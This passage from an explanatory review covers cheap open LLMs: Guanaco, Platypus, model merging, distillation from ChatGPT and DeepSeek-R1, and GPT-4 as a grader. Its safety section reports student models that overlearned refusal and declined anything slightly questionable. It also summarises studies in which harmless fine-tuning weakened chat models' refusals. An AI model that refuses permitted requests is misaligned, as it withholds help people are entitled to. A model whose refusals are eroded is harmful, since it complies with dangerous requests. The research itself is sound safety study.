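| Guanaco-65B | 1023 (2) | 1022 (2) |
| Guanaco-7B | 1010 (3) | 879 (8) |
| Guanaco-33B | 1009 (4) | 992 (3) |
| Vicuna-13B | 984 (5) | 974 (4) |
| Guanaco-13B | 975 (6) | 913 (6) |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 916 (7) | 966 (5) |
| Bard (Google) | 909 (8) | 902 (7) |

Dettmers and colleagues report a Spearman correlation of 0.55 between the human and GPT-4 rankings, where 1 would mean the same order. Nearly all the disagreement comes from Guanaco-7B, which people placed third and GPT-4 placed last. Without it, the only difference would be that ChatGPT and Guanaco-13B swap places.

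The human judges' ranking of Guanaco-7B is odd. They placed it above the 13-billion version and level with the 33-billion one, although all three had the same training data and the larger models score much higher on MMLU, a test of knowledge (36.6, 46.4 and 57.0, from smallest to largest). GPT-4's ranking follows size and is at least as plausible. The human judges also agreed only moderately with one another, at 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. GPT-4's agreement with the human majority was 0.25. When the researchers themselves compared Guanaco-65B's answers with ChatGPT's, they often disagreed about which was better.

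The judges also differed over GPT-4's own answers. The human ratings imply that GPT-4 would beat Guanaco-65B about 71 percent of the time, and GPT-4's ratings imply 87 percent. GPT-4 may have favored its own answers, or it may have noticed mistakes that hurried online workers missed. The ratings alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

Guanaco's near-tie with ChatGPT also depended on which questions were used. On 953 requests from a held-out part of OASST1, GPT-4 ranked ChatGPT slightly above Guanaco-65B, even though Guanaco had been trained on data from the same source. The paper concludes that the chatbot benchmarks of the time were "not trustworthy" for judging chatbot quality.

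Guanaco's weakest subject was mathematics. When prompted to factorise 1833, it produced a false claim that the number is prime, followed by a factorisation that multiplies out to 306. Dettmers and colleagues point out both errors but give the answer as 3 × 17 × 43, which equals 2193. The correct factorisation is 3 × 13 × 47.

Chat ratings and test scores could conflict. Of the eight datasets in the study, FLAN v2, a large collection of conventional language tasks, produced the best MMLU score at every model size but also the worst chatbots. Its 65-billion-parameter version earned 48.4 percent of ChatGPT's points. Training on Guanaco's conversations, by contrast, slightly lowered LLaMA-65B's MMLU score, from 63.4 to 62.2. Platypus was trained on data chosen with the subjects of such tests in mind.

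### How Platypus's makers chose and checked their questions

*Platypus* (Lee, Hunter and Ruiz, 2023) introduced Open-Platypus, a collection of about 25,000 questions from 11 open datasets, mostly on science, mathematics and logic. Its core is MATH, a set of competition problems, with step-by-step solutions from OpenAI's PRM800K dataset. The rest includes university science questions, logic puzzles, programming exercises and a filtered part of Guanaco's training data.

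Language models wrote only about 10 percent of Platypus's training questions, so Platypus is largely not a distilled model in the way Alpaca is. That figure doesn't cover the answers, though. An OpenAI model wrote the solutions in PRM800K, and people then marked each step as right or wrong, so Platypus still learned partly from a stronger model.

After deleting exact duplicates, the group looked for questions that were nearly the same. A program called an embedding model turned each question into a vector, a list of numbers, in such a way that questions with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The similarity of two questions is the cosine of the angle between their vectors *u* and *v*:

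$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

If two questions scored above 0.8, the group kept only the one with the longer answer, on the theory that a longer answer probably explains more. This can catch paraphrases, which the word-overlap filter in Self-Instruct misses. Keeping the longer answers may also have taught the model to write longer answers itself, which GPT-4 tends to reward as a judge.

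The next step was to look for contamination. The group compared the training questions with those in the benchmarks they planned to use, and sorted every pair above the same threshold by hand into three groups:

- **Duplicates.** One training question asks how many edges a complete graph with 10 vertices has. The test question asks the same thing after a sentence defining a complete graph. The answer to both is 45.
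- **Grey area.** Both questions ask for the largest organ of the human body, but the training answer is "epidermis" and the test answer is "skin".
- **Similar but different.** Both questions rotate the region between the curves *y* = *x* and *y* = *x*² and ask for the volume. The training question rotates it about the *x*-axis, which gives 2π/15, and the test question about the *y*-axis, which gives π/6.

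Only the duplicates counted as real leaks, but the group removed all three kinds. MATH contained 77 duplicates, and two general chat datasets contained 13 each. The group also found 71 duplicates in SciQ, a set of science questions, and left the whole set out of Open-Platypus.

This was careful work by the standards of 2023, but it protected only the benchmarks the group had in mind. PRM800K mixes test and training questions from MATH, and Platypus trained on both, so a high score on MATH would mean little. Lee and colleagues warn users to check for overlap before trying other benchmarks.

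Training used LoRA with the rank and *α* both set to 16, so the scaling factor was 1. The adapters amounted to 0.27 percent of the weights in the 13-billion-parameter model and 0.2 percent in the 70-billion one. Training the smaller model took 5 hours on one GPU, while Alpaca, a model about half its size, took 24 GPU-hours. The larger model took 22 hours on four GPUs, according to the paper.

### What merging added

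Platypus became known for reaching first place on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which Hugging Face set up in 2023 to compare openly available models on the same tests under the same conditions. At the time, the leaderboard used MMLU and three other multiple-choice tests: ARC (school science questions), HellaSwag (choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). No person or LLM judge compared written replies, so a model could have come first without being able to write good ones.

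On 10 August 2023, Platypus2-70B ranked fifteenth among the open models, with an average of 70.06. Platypus2-70B-instruct was first, with 73.13. According to its Hugging Face model card, it is a merge of Platypus2-70B and Upstage's Llama-2-70b-instruct-v2.

Merging combines the weights of two models without further training. Here, both models started from Llama 2. If Upstage's tuning changed a matrix from *W* to *W* + *U*, and the Platypus adapter adds a correction *P*, the merged model uses *W* + *U* + *P*. It isn't obvious that this should work, because *P* was trained without *U*.

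Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, explain why it often does. Two networks trained from scratch may assign the same job to different internal units, so combining them weight by weight mixes unrelated things. Models tuned from the same starting point keep the arrangement they inherited, and their weights stay close together. For the simplest kind of merge, the average of two models with weights *θ*₁ and *θ*₂, the survey gives this bound on the loss *ℓ*:

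$$\ell\!\left(\frac{\theta_1+\theta_2}{2}\right) - \frac{\ell(\theta_1)+\ell(\theta_2)}{2} \;\le\; \frac{K}{8}\,\lVert\theta_1-\theta_2\rVert^2$$

Here *K* limits how sharply the loss can curve. If the two models are half as far apart, the largest possible damage falls to a quarter. The bound covers averaging, while Lee and colleagues added one model's full correction to the other. The bound also doesn't guarantee any improvement, so the gain from a merge has to be measured by testing.

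Upstage's model scored 72.95 on its own, so the merge scored 0.18 points higher. The table gives the same comparison for all five merges in the paper.

| Merged model | Platypus alone | Partner alone | Merged | Gain over partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platypus2-70B-instruct | 70.06 | 72.95 | 73.13 | +0.18 |
| Camel-Platypus2-70B | 70.06 | 70.97 | 71.60 | +0.63 |
| Dolphin-Platypus2-70B | 70.06 | 70.76 | 70.69 | −0.07 |
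| Stable-Platypus2-13B | 61.35 | 62.91 | 63.96 | +1.05 |
| Camel-Platypus2-13B | 61.35 | 62.19 | 62.62 | +0.43 |

Four of the five merges beat both of their parents, which is some evidence that merging helps, but the gains are small. Nearly all of the top-ranked model's 0.18-point gain came from ARC, where its score rose from 71.08 to 71.84, or about nine more correct answers out of 1,172. The paper's abstract attributes the leaderboard result to training with little compute on a small, good dataset, but Upstage's model already had most of the winning score.

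The effect of merging also varied widely between subjects, which the averages don't show. In the top-ranked model, the merge raised the abstract algebra score by 6 points and lowered the college physics score by almost 9. All three 70-billion-parameter merges got worse at college physics, which is surprising because the adapter was trained mainly on science and mathematics. Each MMLU subject has relatively few questions, so some of these changes are probably noise.

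Lee and colleagues suggest that merging broadens a model's knowledge, citing "consistently" improved TruthfulQA scores, but their figures give this little support. The two 13-billion-parameter merges gained 2 to 3 points on TruthfulQA, while the 70-billion ones changed by +0.01, +0.31 and −0.78.

### Later evidence on merging

Hugging Face now hosts hundreds of thousands of LoRA adapters, so a reliable method for combining other people's adapters would be valuable. Two recent studies tried this with models uploaded by ordinary users. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (2025) compared several methods on four starting models, merging up to twelve tuned versions. The best was Task Arithmetic, which adds up the changes from each tuning run, much as Lee and colleagues did. As more models were merged, the result became more likely to beat the starting model,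 and its gain grew. TIES, a more elaborate method that discards small changes and resolves conflicts between the rest, became unstable for some models as the number merged grew.

Beating the starting model is a weak test of merging, however, because most methods of weighting the adapters need examples of the task, and a developer who has examples could train a new adapter on them instead. *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging* (Liu, Je and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches using 958 public adapters for Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct on 62 tasks, allowing 100 examples for each task.

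Without any adapter, the model averaged 46.7 percent. A simple average of 30 randomly chosen adapters raised this to 49.6, and the group's method, which picks promising adapters and tunes their weights on 100 examples, reached 65.2. But a single new adapter trained on the same examples reached 65.7. Merging that new adapter with 30 public ones gave 67.5.

Most of the last gain didn't depend on anything the public adapters had learned. When Liu and colleagues replaced the numbers in those adapters with random ones and repeated the merge, the score was almost the same, at 67.2. They suspect that the extra adapters act as regularisation, which keeps the model from fitting its few examples too closely.

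Adapters for closely related tasks did help. When the group merged adapters they had trained on the other 61 tasks, the results were consistently better than with public adapters. As they excluded the most relevant ones, the advantage shrank until it was close to that of random numbers. Earlier studies had often used adapters trained uniformly on related tasks, which may explain why merging looked more promising in them.

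The random-number test would have been useful for Platypus as well. Lee and colleagues didn't add a meaningless adapter of the same size to Upstage's model, so we can't tell whether the 0.18 points came from the science questions. The comparison with Liu and colleagues isn't exact, since Lee and colleagues didn't tune any merging weights. Still, a gain of nine ARC questions is too small to show that merging combined the two models' knowledge.

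### The end of the leaderboard

The leaderboard also encouraged merging, because anyone could easily combine two high-scoring models and submit the result. Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* described some highly ranked models as products of more than 20 successive rounds of tuning and merging. By then, the maintainers had evaluated more than 7,500 models, many of which attracted few users.

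They replaced all the tests in June 2024 because the best models had reached human level on ARC, HellaSwag and MMLU, some of the tests contained errors, and some developers had included TruthfulQA and GSM8K in their tuning data. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems that the leaderboard had added after Platypus came out. In an earlier discussion on Hugging Face, a member of the leaderboard team had acknowledged "an issue with data contamination", and a user recalled that many of the top models had disappeared from the top of the rankings when the new tests arrived.

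The second version used six harder tests and set the score for random guessing to zero. On a test with four choices, guessing had previously earned about 25 points. One of the new tests consisted of the hardest problems from MATH, so any model trained on Open-Platypus might already have seen some of the questions.

This version lasted less than a year. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that it stopped taking submissions on 13 March 2025 because its tests no longer covered the abilities that mattered most in new models, such as reasoning and acting as agents. Hugging Face's *OpenEvals* now lists the project as archived, with more than 11,000 models evaluated. The day after it closed, burtenshaw recommended Chatbot Arena, in a post on the site, as the first place to look for the best model. One commenter objected that hobbyists had lost the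 only ranking where they could compare their own models with everyone else's.

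## What the cheap models learned from their teachers and what they did not

GPT-4 had rated Vicuna at more than 90 percent of ChatGPT's quality, although Vicuna's developers called it poor at mathematics and unreliable on facts. Either Vicuna had acquired most of ChatGPT's ability, or it had learned to imitate ChatGPT's style and GPT-4 had missed the difference. Two papers from May 2023 favoured the second explanation. Later work found conditions under which models trained on another model's outputs learn much more than its style.

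### The case against imitation

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained models to imitate ChatGPT. They use "imitation" to mean distilling a model whose weights and training data are secret. Their main dataset combined about 50,000 ShareGPT conversations, 27,000 ChatGPT answers from a published collection and 10,000 exchanges with ChatGPT bots on public Discord channels. They fine-tuned GPT-2, with 1.5 billion weights, and LLaMA, with 7 and 13 billion, on amounts of data ranging from 0.3 million to 150 million tokens.

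About 70 workers on Mechanical Turk compared the students' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new requests, without knowing which model had written which. They rated around 70 percent of the students' answers as good as ChatGPT's or better. The requests included no programming tasks, because such workers can't check them reliably. GPT-4's ratings followed the same trends as the workers' but favored ChatGPT slightly more.

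But on tests with answer keys, the students did no better than their base models, and sometimes worse, however much imitation data was added. The tests were MMLU, HumanEval (short programming tasks) and Natural Questions (facts found in Wikipedia). The workers' ratings also levelled off quickly as the data grew. A larger base model, by contrast, raised both the test scores and the ratings.

In a second, narrower experiment, the group took ten questions and answers from Natural Questions and had ChatGPT write 6,000 more in the same style. The table shows the percentage of Natural Questions that each model answered correctly. ChatGPT scored 31%.

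| Training data | LLaMA-7B | LLaMA-13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad mix of ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 short factual questions | 22 | 27 |

The larger student closed 7 of the 11 points between its base model and ChatGPT, so imitating one task worked far better than imitating everything. On this test, the 6,000 questions helped more than nearly doubling the model's size, which added 3 points. But answer format may explain part of both results, because the test counts only exact matches. A model that has learned to chat can lose points for putting the right name in a full sentence, and a model that has learned to answer in two or three words can gain points without knowing anything new.

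The student models closely matched ChatGPT's format and tone. When ChatGPT answered a request with a list, untuned LLaMA also gave a list 13 percent of the time, the student trained on the most data did so 81 percent of the time, and a second ChatGPT answer was a list 83 percent of the time. GPT-4 judged the tone authoritative in 57 percent of untuned LLaMA's answers and in 99 percent of answers from a student trained on 20 million tokens of imitation data.

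One request asked how actor-critic algorithms improve on REINFORCE, an older method of training by trial and error. The student model, like ChatGPT, wrote an introduction, a list of differences and a summary, but its content was wrong throughout. For example, it said REINFORCE uses a separate critic for each action, when REINFORCE has no critic. A worker who doesn't know the subject sees two well-organised answers and has little reason to rate the student's lower.

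Gudibande and colleagues attribute the result to the amount of data. Meta had pretrained LLaMA-7B on a trillion tokens, more than 6,000 times their largest imitation set, so it would be surprising if the smaller set supplied knowledge that the larger one lacked. They also warn that if the teacher's answers contain facts the student doesn't know, the student may learn to guess. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites two later studies in which forcing new knowledge into a model during fine-tuning led it to make more things up.

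"The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs" concluded that open developers should work on better base models. It also argued that companies with a large lead in base models would probably keep it, and that a company whose only advantage was its tuning data had more to fear from imitators.

### Three thousand conversations

Zheng and colleagues made a similar comparison in their June 2023 paper on GPT-4 as a judge. They fine-tuned LLaMA on ShareGPT collections of different sizes and tested each version on MMLU and on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers to open questions out of ten.

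| Model | Tuning data (tokens) | MMLU (%) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | none | 35.2 | 2.74 |
| Vicuna-7B, 3,000 selected conversations | 4.8 million | 37.3 | 5.95 |
| Vicuna-7B, larger set | 184 million | 44.1 | 6.04 |
| Vicuna-7B, all data | 370 million | 47.1 | 6.00 |
| LLaMA-13B | none | 47.0 | 2.61 |
| Vicuna-13B, all data | 370 million | 52.1 | 6.39 |
| GPT-3.5 | | 70.0 | 7.94 |

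The first 3,000 conversations produced almost the entire rise in GPT-4's grade but less than a fifth of the rise in MMLU. This supports Gudibande and colleagues, since a model can reach its full chat rating with little improvement in its test score. The chat rating also depends little on knowledge. GPT-4 gave practically the same grade to the model trained on 3,000 conversations and the one trained on all the data, although their MMLU scores differ by ten points.

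The MMLU column also qualifies their claim. Trained on all the data, Vicuna-7B gained 11.9 points, as much as it would have gained from switching to the 13-billion-parameter base model, and closed about a third of the gap to GPT-3.5. Gudibande and colleagues had seen no such improvement with up to 150 million tokens of mostly the same kind of data. The amount of data can't easily explain the difference, because Zheng and colleagues already saw a gain of nearly nine points at 184 million tokens. Differences in the two groups' training settings may have mattered more.

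It is also unclear how much of the gain was knowledge. Practice at answering questions can raise a multiple-choice score without adding knowledge, and weak models have the most to gain from it. Vicuna-13B gained only 5.1 points. Wang and colleagues, who compared twelve instruction datasets that year, found a stronger version of the same pattern. Their mixture of datasets raised LLaMA-7B's MMLU score from 31.5 to 44.8, but LLaMA-65B's only from 58.7 to 59.2.

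### The superficial alignment hypothesis

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, where "alignment" means making a model a helpful assistant. The hypothesis holds that a model's knowledge and capabilities are "learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and that later training teaches the model which of the many formats it has seen to use with people. If the hypothesis is right, a developer should need only a small number of good examples, rather than 52,000, and no teacher model.

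The researchers tuned LLaMA-65B on 1,000 examples. Three-quarters came from a heavily filtered set of internet forum posts and how-to articles. They wrote another 200 answers, all in the same helpful tone, and took the last 50 examples from an existing collection of language tasks.

Crowdworkers compared LIMA's answers to 300 requests with those of other models. They judged LIMA's answer equal or better in 65 percent of comparisons with text-davinci-003, 58 percent with Google's Bard, 46 percent with Anthropic's Claude and 43 percent with GPT-4. LIMA also did better than its base model tuned on Alpaca's 52,000 examples. When the researchers checked 50 of LIMA's answers themselves, they rated half excellent and found that six did not do what was requested.

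Further experiments with the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA suggested that the variety and quality of the training data mattered more than its quantity. Filtering the forum answers for quality and style raised the average grade ChatGPT gave the model's answers by half a point on a six-point scale. LIMA could hold a conversation of more than one exchange even though its training data contained none, and adding just 30 handwritten conversations made it much better at this.

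LIMA is good evidence that a model can learn an assistant's manner from little data and without a teacher. It is weaker evidence about capabilities because it relied mainly on people's preferences, which the Berkeley experiment showed can easily miss factual errors.

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, tested capabilities directly by tuning one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 examples from GSM8K, the school mathematics benchmark. The LIMA version solved 14.7 percent of the test problems and the mathematics version 46.5 percent. But when GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, judged the answers, it chose the LIMA version's 84.4 percent of the time and the mathematics version's 0.24 percent. The judge plainly rewarded the chattier style, even on problems with a single correct answer.

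The group also had GPT-4o sort the wrong answers by type. Errors of format had mostly disappeared after 100 training examples, as the hypothesis predicts, while errors of reasoning kept falling up to the full 7,500. Across several model families, accuracy *P* grew with the number of examples *D* roughly as

$$P \propto D^{1/b}$$

where *b* is a constant that depends on the model and the task. If *b* were 5, for instance, doubling the data would raise accuracy by about 15 percent of its previous value. Such a curve has to flatten before it reaches 100 percent, but nothing in it suggests that a thousand examples are enough. Raghavendra and colleagues called the hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification".

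Part of this dispute is about words, since "knowledge" and "capabilities" can mean several things. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, propose a definition that makes the claim measurable. For a task *T*, a target score *δ* and a model with weights *θ*, they define the complexity of the task as the length of the shortest program that reaches the target with the model's help:

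$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\, \mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta \,\}$$

The program can contain training examples, a LoRA adapter or a carefully written prompt, so evidence from all three can be compared in bits. The hypothesis is that many tasks need only a short program when a pretrained model is available, but would need a very long one without it.

Nobody can compute the shortest program, but any program that works sets an upper limit on its length. In experiments with three open models on mathematics, translation and instruction following, 151 kilobytes was enough for strong performance on some of the tasks. For a model that had only been pretrained, the limit for reaching the best scores could be megabytes or even gigabytes. After the developer's later training, the limit for the same scores was several orders of magnitude lower.

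This gives both sides some support, since pretraining made the high scores reachable and later training made them much easier to reach. The measure also leaves out the effort of finding the program. A small adapter can come from a long training run on a lot of data, so a short program doesn't mean that 1,000 examples would have been enough.

### What different datasets taught

Wang and colleagues responded to the Berkeley paper within weeks. They tuned LLaMA-13B separately on each of the twelve datasets and ran the same tests on each resulting model. The table shows a selection of the results. The last column gives the share of requests on which GPT-4 preferred the model's answer to one from text-davinci-003.

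| Dataset | Who wrote the answers | MMLU | GSM8K | Coding | GPT-4's preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 42.3 | 14.5 | 28.6 | |
| Chain of thought | People | 44.2 | 40.0 | 23.7 | 6.0 |
| FLAN v2 | People | 50.6 | 20.0 | 16.8 | 3.2 |
| Alpaca | text-davinci-003 | 45.0 | 9.5 | 29.9 | 21.9 |
| GPT4-Alpaca | GPT-4 | 46.9 | 16.5 | 36.6 | 63.1 |
| ShareGPT | ChatGPT and other models | 49.3 | 27.0 | 34.1 | 70.5 |
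| Mixture of seven | People and models | 49.3 | 40.5 | 35.9 | 56.5 |

The chain-of-thought data, in which people had written out their reasoning step by step, nearly tripled the mathematics score. ShareGPT conversations improved the knowledge, mathematics and coding scores, gains that the Berkeley group had not found with very similar data. But the conversations lowered the score on a multilingual test from 43.2 to 30.5, perhaps because they are mostly in English. Wang and colleagues concluded that imitation can bring significant improvements if the data covers a wide enough range of skills.

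The Alpaca and GPT4-Alpaca datasets offer the most useful comparison. They have the same number of examples and requests of about the same length, but text-davinci-003 wrote the answers in Alpaca and GPT-4 wrote those in GPT4-Alpaca. Training on GPT-4's answers added 7 points each in mathematics and coding, 2 on MMLU, and 41 in GPT-4's preferences. GPT-4's answers were also two and a half times as long as text-davinci-003's.

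Length probably explains much of that last figure. Across the models, the average number of different tokens in an answer had a correlation of 0.96 with GPT-4's preference, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship. The models tuned on chain-of-thought and FLAN data, which contains very short answers, had some of the best test scores, but GPT-4 almost never preferred their answers. The group doubted that GPT-4 was only counting words, but the figures show that its preferences and the tests measured quite different things.

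People's judgements could also conflict. Eighteen raters preferred the answers of a 7-billion-parameter model tuned on the Tülu data mixture to those of a 65-billion-parameter model tuned only on human-written data. But when they judged each answer separately on whether it met the request without significant errors, the larger model scored higher.

The student models still fell short of their teachers. Even with the group's best model chosen for each test, they averaged 87 percent of ChatGPT's performance and 73 percent of GPT-4's. In November 2023, *Camels in a Changing Climate* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2023) repeated the exercise with Llama 2 and an improved data mixture, and trained some versions further on pairs of better and worse answers. The resulting models matched or beat the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 on several benchmarks. The base model, the data and the training method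 had all improved, so the result doesn't show which mattered most.

### Students that learn from the working

The strongest reply to the Berkeley paper is that its students were trained on the wrong kind of output. A chat answer usually gives a conclusion with little of the reasoning behind it. In 2023 Microsoft trained a student model, Orca, on its teacher's explanations. This approach became far more effective once there were teachers that write out long chains of reasoning.

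*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a teacher model, R1, that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. R1 learned to write thousands of tokens of reasoning before answering, often going back to correct itself. DeepSeek then used 800,000 samples from R1 to tune six smaller open models from the Qwen and Llama families. It used only ordinary instruction tuning, the same method used to train Alpaca.

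The students became much better at mathematics. On AIME 2024, a difficult American school competition with numerical answers, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen student solved 55.5 percent of the problems, while GPT-4o solved 9.3 percent. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) retested this student independently, including on the 2025 competition, which took place after DeepSeek had trained R1. On that competition, the student scored 39.0 percent, give or take about 6 points, compared with 8.7 percent for its base model and 10.7 percent for the chat version that Qwen's developers had made from that base. Leaked questions are unlikely to explain such a large difference, and a judge's preferences can't explain it because a program marks the answers.

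The base model still limited the student. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists Qwen2.5-Math, a model specialised in mathematics, as the base of the 7-billion-parameter student, so the base model may already have had some of the ability and needed only the right format to use it. That can't fully explain the results, since a student built on the general-purpose Llama 8B also reached 50.4 percent on AIME 2024. Knowledge was harder to transfer. The smallest student, with 1.5 billion parameters, beat GPT-4o 28.9 to 9.3 on AIME but lost 33.8 to 49.9 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

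DeepSeek also tested whether a student model could do as well through reinforcement learning alone. After more than 10,000 steps of this training, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 47.0 percent on AIME 2024. The same base model scored 72.6 percent when it was tuned on R1's solutions instead. *DeepSeek-R1* calls distillation economical and effective, but adds that going beyond the limits of human intelligence may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

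The Berkeley, Vicuna and DeepSeek experiments differ in at least three respects.

| | Berkeley students | Vicuna-7B | R1's 7B student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | LLaMA-7B | LLaMA-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
| Teacher's output | Chat answers | Chat answers | Solutions with full reasoning |
| Amount | Up to 150 million tokens | 370 million tokens | 800,000 samples |
| Result on a test with an answer key | Natural Questions, 17 to 10 | MMLU, 35.2 to 47.1 | AIME 2025, 8.7 to 39.0 |

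All three changed at once between 2023 and 2025, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed. *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) isolates the effect of the reasoning. Its students learned to carry out tasks on websites from recordings of a teacher doing them. A student completed 41.5 percent of the test tasks when the training data included the teacher's reasoning and 33.6 percent when it didn't. Cutting each passage of reasoning off after 250 characters was worse than removing it, at 26.8 percent, presumably because the student learned to break off mid-thought.

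In the same study, a teacher that was allowed to think longer produced a much worse student, which scored 24.4 percent. The researchers suspect that this teacher did more of its reasoning internally and wrote down only a summary. If so, a developer that hides or condenses its model's reasoning also makes the model harder to copy.

A stronger teacher isn't always better. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) cites findings that small models can struggle to learn from the solutions of much stronger reasoners, and that there can be a best teacher size for a given student.

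Student models copy a teacher's style of reasoning as readily as Alpaca copied its teacher's style of answering. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on 40,000 chemistry solutions written by Moonshot's model Kimi K3. Before training, Qwen went back and revised its reasoning in every solution. Kimi K3 did so in 10.6 percent of its solutions, and after training Qwen did so in 12.6 percent, so it had mostly lost a habit that often helps with hard problems.

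*What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) accepts that much of the difference between a base model and a chat model lies in a narrow range of stylistic words, but argues that reasoning is less superficial. *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (2026) reports that, in a model with 1 billion weights, a little instruction tuning taught the form of a solution and reinforcement learning then improved the reasoning. R1's students improved without any reinforcement learning of their own, which shows that tuning can pass on more than form when the data is plentiful and includes the reasoning steps.

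### Refusals and other safety behaviour

Student models in 2023 easily learned to refuse harmful requests, as one would expect, since refusing is partly a matter of style. Gudibande and colleagues found that their models wrote less toxic text than the base models because they had learned to decline the way ChatGPT does.

Wang and colleagues measured how often models wrote hateful text about particular groups when prompted to. LLaMA-13B did so 82.6 percent of the time. Tuning it on Alpaca's original data lowered the rate to 58.1 percent, while tuning on ShareGPT lowered it to 2.5 percent and tuning on GPT-4's answers to Alpaca-style requests lowered it to 1.2 percent. The ShareGPT and GPT-4 students had lower rates than their teachers, ChatGPT at 27.7 percent and GPT-4 at 10.6 percent. The group suspects that these students had overlearned refusal and rejected anything slightly questionable,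 while the teachers' responses balanced caution with helpfulness.

A model can also learn to respond safely to harmful requests without a teacher model. LIMA's training data included 13 toxic or malicious requests, with handwritten answers that refused at least in part and explained why. The model responded safely to 80 percent of 30 sensitive test requests, but to only 6 of the 10 malicious ones. It was more likely to fail when the malicious intent was implicit.

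All these students started from base models, which had no trained refusals to lose. Many developers now fine-tune a finished chat model instead, which can have the opposite effect, weakening the model's refusals. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) trained LoRA adapters for seven chat models with 8 to 32 billion weights, using 1,600 examples from one of five harmless datasets and repeating each run three times. They counted a model's refusals as weakened if its rate of compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points.

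Training on Alpaca's data weakened refusals in all 21 runs, raising compliance by a median of 22 points. Dolly, a general instruction dataset written by people, had a similar effect, weakening refusals in 18 runs, also with a median rise of 22 points, so the cause can't be peculiar to text from OpenAI's models. Code-Alpaca, a programming dataset, weakened refusals in 15 runs. Mathematics problems from GSM8K and medical exam questions mostly left refusals intact. The exception was OLMo-2-13B, whose compliance rose by 23 to 35 points after training on GSM8K.

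Adjusting all the weights did more damage than training an adapter. The two models tuned this way on the three general datasets complied with 1 and 3 percent of harmful requests before tuning and 41 to 84 percent afterwards. Repeated runs with the same model and data could differ by as much as 26 points, so a developer who tests only one run may get a misleading result.

The tuned models still distinguished harmful from harmless requests internally. Cao and colleagues fitted a simple classifier to each original model's internal activity and applied it unchanged to the tuned versions. At the end of the request, the classifier separated the two kinds almost perfectly in every tuned model, including those that complied with most harmful requests. Just before the answer began, however, the signal for harmful requests had moved towards the harmless side.

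Mathematics data isn't always safe. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports substantial damage from tuning two models on GSM8K. One of them, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, had kept its refusals after training on the same benchmark in experiments by Cao and colleagues. The results probably depend on training settings as well as data, which makes it hard to declare any dataset harmless in advance. *Lost in Refusal* (2026) advises developers to repeat their safety tests after every such tuning run, in every language the model will serve, including those missing from the training data. It also suggests adding five copies each of a few dozen of the original model's refusals to the data, then measuring how many harmless requests the tuned model refuses.

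## GPT-4 as a grader, from Vicuna's 80 questions to MT-Bench

The claim that Vicuna had more than 90 percent of ChatGPT's quality was based on 80 questions, and GPT-4 both wrote the questions and graded the answers. Within three months the same research group had built a more careful test, MT-Bench, and compared GPT-4's judgments with people's. The two agreed over 80 percent of the time, a figure that papers on LLM judges still cite in 2026. They agreed less often on closely matched models, which developers most need help comparing.

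### How Vicuna got its 92 percent

The Vicuna Team chose eight question categories, including roleplay, coding and mathematics, and Fermi problems (rough estimates of things that are hard to measure). GPT-4 wrote ten questions for each. The team collected answers from LLaMA, Alpaca, ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Vicuna, then put Vicuna's answer and one other model's answer into a single prompt for GPT-4 to grade.

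Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) reprint the wording of the grading prompt in *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*. GPT-4 had to give each assistant one score from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail, with the two scores on the first line and an explanation after them. The table shows the totals over all 80 questions.

| Rival | Rival's total | Vicuna's total | Vicuna's total as a share of the rival's |
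|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-13B | 513 | 694 | 135% |
| Alpaca-13B | 583 | 704 | 121% |
| Bard | 664 | 655.5 | 99% |
| ChatGPT | 693 | 638 | 92% |

The headline figure is the last one, 638 divided by 693. Vicuna's answers were the same in every row, but their total varied from 638 to 704 depending on the rival. GPT-4 evidently graded each answer partly by comparison with the one next to it. Vicuna's 704 beside Alpaca is higher than ChatGPT's 693 beside Vicuna, so comparing those two totals would make Vicuna look like the better chatbot.

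The percentage is also hard to interpret because GPT-4 gave fairly high scores even to poor answers. It preferred Vicuna to the untuned base model LLaMA on more than 90 percent of the questions, yet LLaMA still earned 74 percent of Vicuna's points. Vicuna's 92 percent of ChatGPT's score could therefore reflect a large gap. The results for individual questions are easier to understand. GPT-4 rated Vicuna's answer at least as good as ChatGPT's on 45 percent of them and preferred ChatGPT's on the rest. The Vicuna team said that a more rigorous evaluation was still needed.

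### MT-Bench and its three grading formats

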